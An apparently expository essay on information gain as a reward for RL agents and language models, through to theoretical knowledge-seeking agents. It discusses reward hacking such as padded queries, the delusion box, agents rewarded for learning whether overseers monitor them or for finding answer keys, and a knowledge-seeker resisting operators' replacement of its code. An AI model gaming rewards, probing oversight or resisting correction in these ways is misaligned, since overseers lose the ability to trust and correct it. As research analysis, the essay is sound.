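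The two motives are hard to tell apart in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a patch of dirt. Suppose a delivery robot stops to dig up an odd patch beside the road. Digging takes time worth 5 points, but one such patch in a hundred hides something worth 1,000 points, so a dig turns up 10 points' worth on average. The robot would therefore dig whether it wanted the information for its own sake or for another goal.

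Now suppose the robot knows that a survey has shown nothing valuable lies under this road, but not why the patch is discoloured. The robot could still learn as much about the discolouration as before, but it no longer expects to find anything valuable. Slight doubt about the survey would not justify digging. If the robot thought there was a 1% chance that the survey was worthless, the dig would earn 0.1 points on average, less than the 5 points deducted for digging. Digging would gain points on average only if the robot thought the survey was more likely worthless than not.

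The robot might still dig to learn what discolouration means, because that could help it with patches on other roads. The experimenter can rule this out by running the test on the robot's last delivery, provided the robot knows it is the last.

If the robot digs even then, it may be following a rule it learned in training, where no one had surveyed the ground and digging up odd patches was worthwhile on average. Repeating the test would help if the robot can still learn. A robot that digs for treasure should give up after enough empty holes, while one that digs to find out should carry on as long as the patches puzzle it. A robot that can no longer learn will follow its rule either way. Whether or not the robot values what it finds, its digging counts as a drive in the sense used here, because it keeps investigating when there is nothing to gain.

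## Information gain as a training reward for neural networks and language models

A neural network agent stores its knowledge in thousands or billions of weights, so researchers who reward it for information gain have to approximate that gain. The approximation they choose determines which discoveries the agent is rewarded for.

### Changing weights and disagreeing networks

In *VIME* (2016), Houthooft, Chen and colleagues trained simulated robots that used a network to predict the results of their actions. The network was *Bayesian*, which means that it held a bell-shaped distribution over the possible values of each weight instead of a single number. After each step, the program worked out how the new data would change these distributions, and paid the agent the KL divergence from old to new:

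$$r_t^{i} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{t+1}(\theta)\,\|\,q_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $q_t$ for the beliefs about them at step $t$. The reward is Bayesian surprise about the weights. This reward helped agents learn tasks with sparse rewards, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

VIME treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent. If a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, data can determine the sum but leave each weight uncertain. Independent distributions can't represent this, so the reward may misjudge how much the agent has learned. VIME also rewards realised information gain, so an agent can earn reward when its beliefs move back and forth.

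Later systems replaced the Bayesian network with an *ensemble*, a handful of ordinary networks that learn the same prediction from different starting weights. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, rewarded agents for going where the networks' predictions differed. With enough data about a screen showing random images, all the networks should settle on the same average image, so the reward fades even though the predictions stay wrong. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) used disagreement to estimate the information gain from an action before the agent took it.

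An ensemble is a rough substitute for a full set of beliefs. Networks that learned from the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent then earns nothing for going where it has most to learn. Disagreement also differs from information gain, because noise limits how much one observation can teach. If the disagreement and the noise both follow bell curves, the expected information gain is

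$$\mathrm{EIG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the networks' predictions and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise. If these are 3 and 1, an observation is worth 1 bit. If the noise variance is 48 instead, the same disagreement is worth only 0.04 bits, yet a reward for disagreement alone would pay equally for both. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) estimates information gain from an ensemble and adds it to standard algorithms, including ones that already reward agents for varying their actions. It adjusts the weight on the information term during training, so the designer doesn't have to fix it by hand.

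These methods suit agents that must learn how a world responds to their movements. It is less clear how to apply them to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) calls it an open question which exploration methods from earlier deep reinforcement learning, if any, can scale to such models.

### A reward that depends on the correct answer

Language models offer another way to measure what an agent knows. A language model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so a program can calculate the probability that the model gives to any answer. Suppose a model playing Twenty Questions gives the secret word, "violin", a probability of 1%. It asks whether the word names a musical instrument, is told that it does, and now gives "violin" 8%. The reward for the question is $\log_2(0.08/0.01)$, or 3 bits.

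This is *answer-conditioned information gain*. For a correct answer $a^*$ and the conversation $h_t$ up to turn $t$, it is

$$g_t = \log p(a^*\mid h_t) - \log p(a^*\mid h_{t-1})$$

Many papers call this quantity "information gain", although Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *IG-Search* that their version is not information gain in Shannon's sense. The two are closely related, but expected information gain averages this log ratio over every answer the agent considers possible, while the training reward uses only the answer the designer knows to be right.

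The difference shows when evidence is misleading. Suppose the model has narrowed the word down to four instruments and gives each 25%:

| What the model learns | Fall in entropy about the word (bits) | Answer-conditioned gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that raises "violin" to 85% and lowers the others to 5% each | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| Evidence that raises "piano" to 85% and lowers the others to 5% each | 1.15 | −2.32 |
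| The name of the person answering the questions | 0 | 0 |

Only answer-conditioned gain distinguishes progress towards the right answer from growing confidence in a wrong one. Neither reward gives credit for the name. Answer-conditioned gain also requires a known correct answer during training, so it cannot be used on questions that nobody has solved.

Researchers use information gain as a reward because outcome rewards give little guidance about individual steps. Much of the recent work builds on *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average. With an outcome reward alone, every step in an attempt gets the same credit, even if one question was useful and another was wasted. If all the attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns almost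 nothing.

A common remedy is to use the information gain as the reward at every turn before the last and the outcome reward at the last turn. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) takes this approach from an earlier method, IGPO. The gain is computed from the probabilities of the model being trained, but the training program treats it as a fixed score. Training therefore makes the actions that led to a large gain more likely, but does not directly raise the probability of the answer.

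### Learning to play Twenty Questions

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, tested such a reward on Twenty Questions. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, works as follows:

1. The model asks a yes-or-no question, and a larger model that knows the secret word answers it.
2. The program prompts the model with "Is the secret" and reads off $b_t$, the probability that the model gives to the secret word as the continuation.
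3. The program calculates $\log(b_t/b_{t-1})$ and replaces any negative value with zero.
4. It multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the outcome reward, which the model earns by naming the word within 20 turns. It subtracts penalties for badly formatted questions, for repetition and for using many turns.
5. It compares the total with those for the same turn in other games about the same word, 16 games in all, and strengthens the questions that did better than average.

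The reward for turn $t$ is therefore

$$r_t = r^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \max\!\left(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\right) + r^{\text{penalty}}$$

where the penalty term is zero or negative.

Before training with this reward, Auzina and colleagues checked that the belief $b_t$ tracked progress. They fed their small models games played by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The small models' belief in the secret word rose during the games, and rose more in games that DeepSeek won. In another check, the program generated eight candidate questions at each turn and chose the one whose answer would raise the belief most. This improved the success rate, but it could serve only as a check because it required knowing the secret word.

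The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 1,000 words and tested them on 433 others. The models never saw a list of possible words. Both had first learned from 8,918 example turns, and the comparison method, StarPO, used GRPO without the belief reward:

| Training | Success, 1.7 billion parameters | Success, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example turns only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
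| With outcome-based training | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| With ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters and no special training for the game, succeeded 14.4% of the time. The models trained with ΔBelief-RL also cut down on repeated questions faster than those trained on outcomes, although both methods penalised long games.

Replacing negative values with zero made training more stable, because large falls in belief had otherwise outweighed the outcome reward. But it also means an agent could, in principle, earn more reward by losing confidence and regaining it. When negative values are kept, the gains in a game add up to the change in log belief from start to finish. If the belief goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again, the gains total 2 bits. With negative values set to zero, they total 4 bits. The penalties for repetition and long games reduce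 this advantage.

The weight on the belief reward mattered even more. Training worked best with $\lambda = 0.1$ and collapsed when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or higher. Auzina and colleagues note that the belief reward has no upper limit, whereas the outcome reward stays within a fixed range. If a model's belief rises from one in ten thousand to 90% over a game, the belief rewards, measured in natural logarithms, add up to 9.1. The weighted total is 0.9 at a weight of 0.1 and 4.6 at a weight of 0.5. The collapse may therefore come from the mismatch in size between the two rewards, and doesn't show that the models came to prefer information to winning.

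The trained models also did better on tasks they had not practised. In *Guess My City*, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the one trained on outcomes by 12.6 percentage points. It asked about general features of the city, while the other models tended to try specific places. It led by 28.5 points in *Murder Mystery*, where the model questions an informant and picks one of five suspects, and by 11.1 points in a simulated customer service task, where the model must identify a broken function and suggest a fix. The smaller model also led on all three tasks, by 3.6 to 24.5 points.

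The improvement also extended to games longer than those in training, which were limited to 20 questions. When the researchers allowed 50, the larger model's success rate was 26 points higher than the outcome-trained model's. Each of these tasks has a hidden fact and a reason to find it, so the results show that the models became better at asking useful questions, but not whether they would ask when the answer was useless.

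### When higher scores come with less information

Outcome rewards can improve an agent's scores without improving the questions it asks. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two tasks and measured separately how well it gathered information and how well it used that information.

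One task was to estimate a user's preferences by asking them to compare two items on chosen attributes. Comparing two laptops is informative if one is cheaper and the other lighter, but if one is both, the choice won't reveal which attribute matters more. The other task, MediQ, gave the model a medical question and a short description of a patient, and let it interview a simulated patient. For this task, the researchers counted the new clinical facts that each of the model's questions drew out.

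On both tasks, the outcome reward rose during training while information gathering levelled off or declined. To see how much the MediQ model relied on the interview, Zou and colleagues replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the score from 41.25 to 30.5 before reinforcement learning and from 61 to 55.5 afterwards, so the patient's replies added about half as many points after training as before. The trained model also stuck more closely to its first judgement.

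Zou and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses that reinforce each other. When a model uses answers poorly, good questions earn no more reward than bad ones, so training doesn't strengthen them. Poor questions then bring in little evidence, so the model gets little practice in using it. To test this, they kept the questions the same but passed the replies to hand-written rules or a stronger model. The link between informative questions and reward became much stronger.

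Their remedy keeps the outcome reward but shifts credit within each attempt towards steps that pass a simple check for usefulness, such as a question that drew out a new fact. Across nine tasks, it raised final performance by up to 60 points.

This complicates the idea that outcome rewards alone could give a policy a drive for information, as they gave Langosco and colleagues' agents a drive for keys. Those agents needed keys to solve the mazes, but a model can answer many medical questions by guessing from the opening description. Outcome rewards did raise success in Twenty Questions, where a player who learns nothing has almost no chance of winning. Outcome training may therefore encourage or suppress inquiry depending on how well a model can score without asking questions.

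### Search agents and misleading documents

Answer-conditioned gain is most often used for language models that answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the documents that come back, and either searches again or answers. Liang and colleagues score each query by comparing the probability of the correct answer after the model has read the documents it found with the average probability after it has read random documents from other questions. A comparison with no documents would be less fair, because the length of the text also affects the probabilities.

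A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward answered an average of 43.0% of questions exactly right across seven question sets. The best competing method that scored whole attempts reached 41.4%, and another that also scored individual steps reached 42.1%. The improvement is small, but the method added only about 6% to training time.

Searches can also produce a negative gain. Hu and colleagues regard this as a useful penalty because it discourages searches that confuse the model. Liang and colleagues found that applying negative gains at full strength could make the model stop searching altogether, since not searching avoids the penalty, so they cut negative gains to a tenth of their size.

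A good query can sometimes produce a negative gain. If the model can already answer the question correctly, even relevant documents can slightly lower its confidence by mentioning competing facts. Liang and colleagues therefore treat small gains and losses as zero.

A positive gain can be misleading too. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, trained a model to choose which documents to read and measured the gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure stayed the same as the policy changed. Total gain averaged 4.06 for attempts that ended in a correct answer and 2.10 for those that ended in a wrong one. An agent can find good evidence, then misread it or fail to draw the conclusion, and still receive about half the reward of a successful attempt.

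Dou also found that the gain reward kept training from collapsing. With a reward for outcomes alone, the model improved at first, but by step 150 all its answers broke the required format and received the same penalty, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. With the gain reward, scores within a group continued to vary and the model kept improving, until it reached a score of 0.518 for overlap with the correct answer. The experiment used one small model and only two attempts per question, which makes such a collapse more likely.

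Scoring steps one at a time can undervalue evidence that is useful only in combination. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about where the band that made the album *Love Bites* formed. One document names the band as Buzzcocks, and another states that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Together, the two documents raised the probability of the right answer by more than the sum of their separate gains.

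As with ΔBelief-RL, the information-gain reward worked best at a moderate weight. Hu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model averaged 29.9% with a weight of 0, 34.6% with a weight of 0.6, and 32.0% with a weight of 1.

Information gain can also guide training without serving as the reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it mainly to decide which unfinished searches to continue, so that more computation goes to promising ones. The reward still depends on whether a finished search reaches the right answer.

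### Ways to earn the reward without useful learning

The agents that stopped searching had found a way to avoid penalties without learning. Liang and colleagues describe another loophole, which involves the bonus for positive gains. If the program adds that bonus to every token of a query, an agent can increase its total reward by padding its queries. They close the loophole by dividing the bonus by the query's length.

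Models that write practice questions for search agents need a similar safeguard, because a question that seems to require several documents may be answerable from a single passage. *Dr. Free* (2026) rewards the question-writer only for how much the full evidence raises the answer's probability above its probability under the best shortcut, such as reading one passage alone.

A reward that doesn't use a supplied answer is easier to game. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent when a reply changes what it does next. Suppose a user asks for a flight next week. The agent asks where they are leaving from, is told "Lisbon", and searches for flights from Lisbon. The program calculates the log probability of each token in that search, first with the user's reply and then with the reply replaced by "No information found". The average difference per token is the agent's reward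 for asking.

Kong and colleagues prove that, on average, this reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. The proof assumes that the probability without the reply is an average over all the replies the agent might have received, which a fixed placeholder only approximates. They also prove that an agent can't succeed without enough of this information. For example, to identify a user's intention from 16 equally likely ones 90% of the time, an agent needs expected gains that add up to at least 3.14 bits.

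The converse doesn't hold, because a reply can change the next action without helping the user. For example, an agent could ask for the user's favourite colour and then mention it in its next message. Kong and colleagues report that high information gains occurred mainly in exchanges relevant to the task. They reduce the weight on the information reward when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, because the outcome reward then gives enough guidance. Their method outperformed others based on GRPO by 14% to 16%.

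How much reward an agent could get from learning about its overseers depends on how the reward is defined. InfoPO would reward an agent for asking whether anyone was monitoring the conversation if the reply changed the agent's next action. Answer-conditioned gain would reward asking this only if the reply made the correct answer more probable. However, it would give a large reward for finding the answer key, because a document that states the answer raises its probability more than almost any other document would.

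The experiments gave agents few such opportunities. In Twenty Questions, agents could get information only from a player who answered yes or no. Liang and colleagues' agents could search only a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which predates the agents.

### Searching for surprise without training

Bayesian surprise can direct a language model's work without changing the model. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explores a dataset without a research question from a user. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the result to propose further hypotheses.

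To measure surprise, the program repeatedly prompts the model to say whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. It turns the answers into two distributions and calculates the KL divergence between them. A result counts as a surprise only if the model's average belief crosses 50%. For example, if the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 beforehand and never afterwards, its estimated belief falls from 0.75 to 0.41, so the result counts. If it answers "true" 3 times out of 10 afterwards, the estimate falls only to 0.55 and the result isn't counted.

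The program arranges the hypotheses in a tree and searches more in branches that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones. On 21 datasets, with a limit of 500 hypotheses each, it found between 5% and 29% more surprises than other search strategies. People with graduate training in science or engineering agreed that 67% of the findings it counted as surprising were surprising. When the reward was instead the model's direct rating of how surprising a hypothesis was, they agreed on 11%.

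The model here was GPT-4o, and its weights stayed fixed. The reward affected only which branch the program explored next. The prompt told the model to act as a "curious researcher", but the search could not give it a lasting drive.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, identified a flaw in the reward. The system measured every surprise against the model's original beliefs, as if it had made no earlier discoveries, so it could earn a reward for a finding that followed from one it already had. When the researchers showed the model the most closely related earlier findings before asking for its belief, the number of surprises fell by about 37.5% overall. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones appeared.

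A better measure of information gain helps little if the process that proposes actions doesn't respond to it. With the corrected measure as its reward, the system explored different hypotheses but found almost exactly as many genuine surprises as before. The number rose, by about 31% on average, only when Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the system chose its next hypothesis. The new rule skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had largely settled and favoured those least like anything already tested.

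### A skill of asking

For models whose training changes their weights, the closest thing to a test for a drive is an experiment on vague requests. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications might become "Help me work on this article". They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to ask for what was missing. Each question earned a reward for the number of missing facts it recovered, up to a limit, and for its expected effect on the final answer, minus a penalty for each turn.

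The table shows how often the model responded with a question instead of an answer:

| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Request complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

When instructed to ask questions, the model asked about as often when it didn't need to as when it did. Training taught it to distinguish the two cases. The skill partly transferred to a different set of ambiguous questions, where the model asked for clarification in 16.3% of cases, up from 1.1% before training. A second model given the same training went from 1.1% to 34.4%. Both models still answered most of these questions without asking.

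The low rate of questions on complete requests suggests that the model had not learned to ask indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had a drive to gain information for its own sake, because even a model with such a drive would have little to ask about a task when the request left nothing out.

Penalties for extra turns also discourage idle questions. Zhang and colleagues and Auzina and colleagues both used such penalties in training, so a question that led nowhere lowered the model's reward. This should favour models that ask only when asking increases their reward, which fits Carlsmith's argument that training against small losses of reward leaves little room for a general curiosity drive.

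None of these experiments tested for a drive directly. An experimenter could test Auzina and colleagues' models for one by telling a model the secret word at the start, leaving some other fact for it to discover, and applying a small penalty for each question.

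## Theoretical agents that want only knowledge

The language models in these experiments had tasks to finish as well as information to gain. Theorists have also studied agents that have no task and act only to learn. No computer could run such an agent exactly, but researchers can prove things about its behavior, which makes it useful for testing whether an agent that seeks only knowledge would deceive itself or put itself in danger.

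### From reward to knowledge

The starting point is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Before it has seen anything, it gives each environment a probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI explores only where it expects exploring to be useful and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

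AIXI needs someone to supply its rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no external rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world. It tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its initial beliefs. Suppose it considers eight worlds equally likely, and pressing a button would light a lamp in four of them. Whether or not the lamp lights, the press rules out four worlds, and the probability of the agent's history falls from 1 to 1/2. Two more tests that each halve the remaining worlds would lower the probability to 1/8 and leave a single world.

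Most learning agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they know. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that a knowledge-seeker avoids this trade-off, because exploring is how it reaches its goal. He had proved that, for some ways of weighting the future, the agent's behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible by its own standard.

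The proof covers only worlds without randomness. Orseau admitted in the interview that the 2011 agent might watch a television tuned to static forever, because the static keeps making the agent's history less probable.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by making information gain the goal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define both agents. In slightly simplified notation, the entropy-seeking agent and the information-seeking agent maximise

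$$V_H = -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_I = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is everything the agent will observe up to the end of its planning period, $\nu$ is a possible environment, $w_\nu$ is the probability the agent currently gives that environment, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability of $e$ in it. The agent's forecast, $\xi(e)$, is the average of $\nu(e)$ over all environments. $V_H$ is the entropy of the forecast, including the uncertainty due to noise, and $V_I$ is the expected information gain about which environment the agent is in. Aslanides and colleagues tested small approximations of these two agents in a maze.

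Even without noise, an entropy-seeker can choose an uninformative action because of how it handles the possibility that the world ends. Some programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so the agent gives some probability to the world ending. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely worlds. Action α ends the world 90% of the time and otherwise shows a digit that reveals which world it is. Action β ends the world half the time and otherwise shows the same digit in both. If the agent leaves out the probability that the world ends when it calculates entropy, α scores 0.432 and β scores 0.5, so it chooses β, which teaches it nothing. If it instead rescales the remaining probabilities to assume that the world continues, α scores 1 bit and β scores 0.

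### What the information-seeker learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI is only guaranteed to learn to predict the results of its own behaviour, so if it always takes the left-hand corridor, it may never find out where the right-hand one leads. The knowledge-seeking agent would take the right-hand corridor for as long as it expected to learn enough there. It also does not count noise as information.

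Finally, the agent avoids traps, which are situations that it cannot leave and in which it sees the same things whatever it does. Orseau contrasts this with an agent that wants to be able to predict its whole future. That agent might jump into a trap on purpose, because everything inside is predictable. The jump has no value for a knowledge-seeker, because it would have nothing more to learn.

An agent will often suspect a trap without being sure. Suppose it is 99% sure that jumping off a ledge would be fatal, and it expects to learn 10 bits from the rest of the world. Jumping would give it an expected 0.181 bits, with 0.081 from finding out whether the fall is fatal and 0.1 from the 1% chance of surviving to learn the other 10. It expects 10 bits if it doesn't jump, so it stays away from the edge. The agent is cautious only because dying would stop it from learning more, so if it knew when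 its last day would be, it would learn the 10 bits first and jump on that day.

These results describe an ideal agent. Leike and Hutter proved that, for finite lifetimes, an ordinary computer could approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker in a weak sense. A program would keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on a good one, but nobody could tell when it had.

### The delusion box

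A robot rewarded for a tidy room could hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models this kind of shortcut with a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent gives the box a program, which the box applies to the incoming observation before the agent sees it. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box to change what they see, once they had explored enough to suspect it was there.

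The reward-seeker receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can tell the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having a box and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

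$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If it can earn 0.5 per step honestly, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that it has a box.

The goal-seeker wants to reach a goal once, judges success by its observations alone, and halves the value of success for each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten real steps, while three false observations would look like success. Faking success is then worth 128 times as much as reaching the goal, so the agent uses the box as soon as it estimates the chance that it has one at more than 1 in 128.

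The prediction-seeker scores a point each time it predicts its next observation correctly. It can program the box to show a sequence it already knows, so that it never makes another mistake. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do this before it understands the world, because learning that some kind of box exists takes fewer mistakes than learning how everything behind the box works.

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box. If four of the eight equally likely worlds contain one, trying the box would show whether it exists, which provides 1 bit of information and leaves four worlds. Using it again can't separate those four, because the box would show the agent the same thing in each. Looking at the world behind the box could yield another 2 bits. In the interview, Orseau said that an agent can't create new knowledge for itself, since it already knows what it would create.

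Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box *consistently*, which allows for occasional use. Their argument is about an ideal version of the agent that already knows which world it is in but still tries to make its history improbable. They expect an agent that has to learn about its world to behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

The argument is vulnerable to noise because it uses the 2011 agent, which treats any improbable history as knowledge. If the box could pass on radio static, that agent could ask for it forever. Orseau accepted that fixating on noise could count as self-delusion.

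An agent that maximises expected information gain does not have this weakness. If the agent knows what program it gave the box, the *data-processing inequality* implies that the box cannot increase the information an observation carries about the outside world. Looking at the world directly is therefore at least as informative as looking through the box, unless the static is itself one of the things the agent is trying to learn about.

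This protection applies to an agent that plans with its own beliefs. A neural network trained on information gain instead receives a number from the training program, and that number can be wrong or manipulated like any other reward. For example, the search agents could get a higher reward by padding their queries.

### Staying intact in order to learn

Nothing in the environment could damage the agents described so far. Ring and Orseau then placed the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and its surroundings could rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment ran the current version of the code. For comparison, they added a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

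The survival agent benefits from learning about dangers, but it can stop exploring too early. If it comes to believe that an action will delete its code for one step, it may never take that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

The reward-seeker behaves much like the survival agent. Once the box is set to give the maximum reward forever, the reward-seeker can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau show that the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent in a simple case, where the only possible replacement for its code is a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and gets no reward.

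The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also use the box, but they have to replace their observations to do so, which hides any approaching danger. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still see the world. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The box becomes more attractive if the real goal is dangerous to reach. A prediction-seeker has to gather information to live longer, but every surprise lowers its score.

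The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because a damaged program might no longer explore well. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid, but argue it would not become a mere survival agent. They explain this with a simpler agent that scores a point for every observation it failed to predict. This agent must keep its code to score, but it must also explore, because it scores nothing by sitting safely in an empty room.

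This self-preservation resembles that of Soares's coffee-fetching robot, which avoids trucks without fearing death. Suppose operators plan to replace a knowledge-seeker's code tonight. The agent expects to learn 100 bits over the next month with its present code and 40 with the new code, so it would sacrifice up to 60 bits to prevent the change. If it expected to learn 150 bits with the new code, it would prefer the replacement, since it values its code only as a means of learning.

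Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as "statements" with "arguments" and prove them only where they can. Because the arguments about changeable code rest on special cases, such as the simpleton, they show how these motives could work but don't establish what every such agent would do.

### Why a thorough explorer comes to grief

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a thorough explorer is almost certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. This need not conflict with the idea that a knowledge-seeker avoids traps, because their theorem is about reward-seeking agents with a very strong guarantee called *asymptotic optimality*. An agent has this guarantee if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. The strong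 version requires this at every late step, and the weak version only on average over time.

Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and make a milder one, which they call No Heaven: the real world never settles into giving the agent almost the maximum reward forever. The strong version of the proof then goes as follows:

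1. Suppose the agent keeps coming to a ledge but jumps off it only five times in its whole existence.
2. There is a computable environment that matches the real one exactly up to that point but gives maximum reward forever after a sixth jump.
3. The agent never jumps a sixth time, so it would behave identically in that environment and would miss the reward every time it came to the ledge. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal.
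4. An agent with the guarantee must therefore jump infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to any other course of action that a program could describe.
5. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 jumps is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 0.004%.

The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it permanently loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this *incapacitation*, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to become unable to harm itself. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which the opportunity may remain but must become rare.

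Two of the agents this applies to, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts, during which they act like the 2013 knowledge-seeker. BayesExp explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the way these agents explore gets them destroyed or incapacitated even when the No Heaven assumption is false.

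The theorem is consistent with the result about traps because the two use different standards. The theorem's guarantee covers every computable environment, no matter how improbable the agent considers it, but compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent stuck in a pit therefore meets the standard if no policy could get it out. When choosing what to do, however, a knowledge-seeker weighs the possibilities by their probability and counts everything it would fail to learn in the pit as a loss.

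A Bayesian agent that maximises average reward can also decline to take a risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent presses it after some unknown time and 0 before then, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. At the start, trying the second button once and then using the first is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even though this may be a mistake. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring in this way.

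A knowledge-seeker would still have something to learn from the second button. Similarly, if it had less than about 0.08 bits left to learn elsewhere, it would learn more by jumping off the ledge than by staying away. The result about traps therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay safe once the rest of the world has become familiar.

In the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant looked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful, but found that requiring good performance across a distribution of environments soon leads back to maximising expected utility.

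Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information from letting the mentor act. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the earlier asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee uses information gain to decide when to ask for help, but its goal is still reward. Its safety depends on the mentor, because a reckless mentor would explore recklessly on its behalf.

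### Agents inside their own world

AIXI and the basic knowledge-seekers are separate from the environment they learn about. The environment receives their actions and returns observations, but it can't alter the program that chooses the actions. Orseau pointed out to Muehlhauser that such an agent can still have beliefs about its body. It could predict, for example, that a falling anvil would crush its sensors. It could also learn about cameras, operators and power switches, which are part of the environment. But it has no hypotheses about its own program, because its hypotheses describe only how the environment responds to its actions.

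A real AI system runs on a computer that people can open, copy and alter. Ring and Orseau's changeable agents are closer to this situation, although an indestructible outside computer still runs their code. In other work, Ring and Orseau studied agents whose memories the environment can rewrite, and Orseau said that such an agent would generally have difficulty noticing the changes.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) form hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so it has to resolve uncertainty about itself. What it learns about itself can also be evidence about others. If it finds that it tends to cooperate, it has reason to expect another copy of the same model to cooperate too. Its predictions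 converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that meets this condition.

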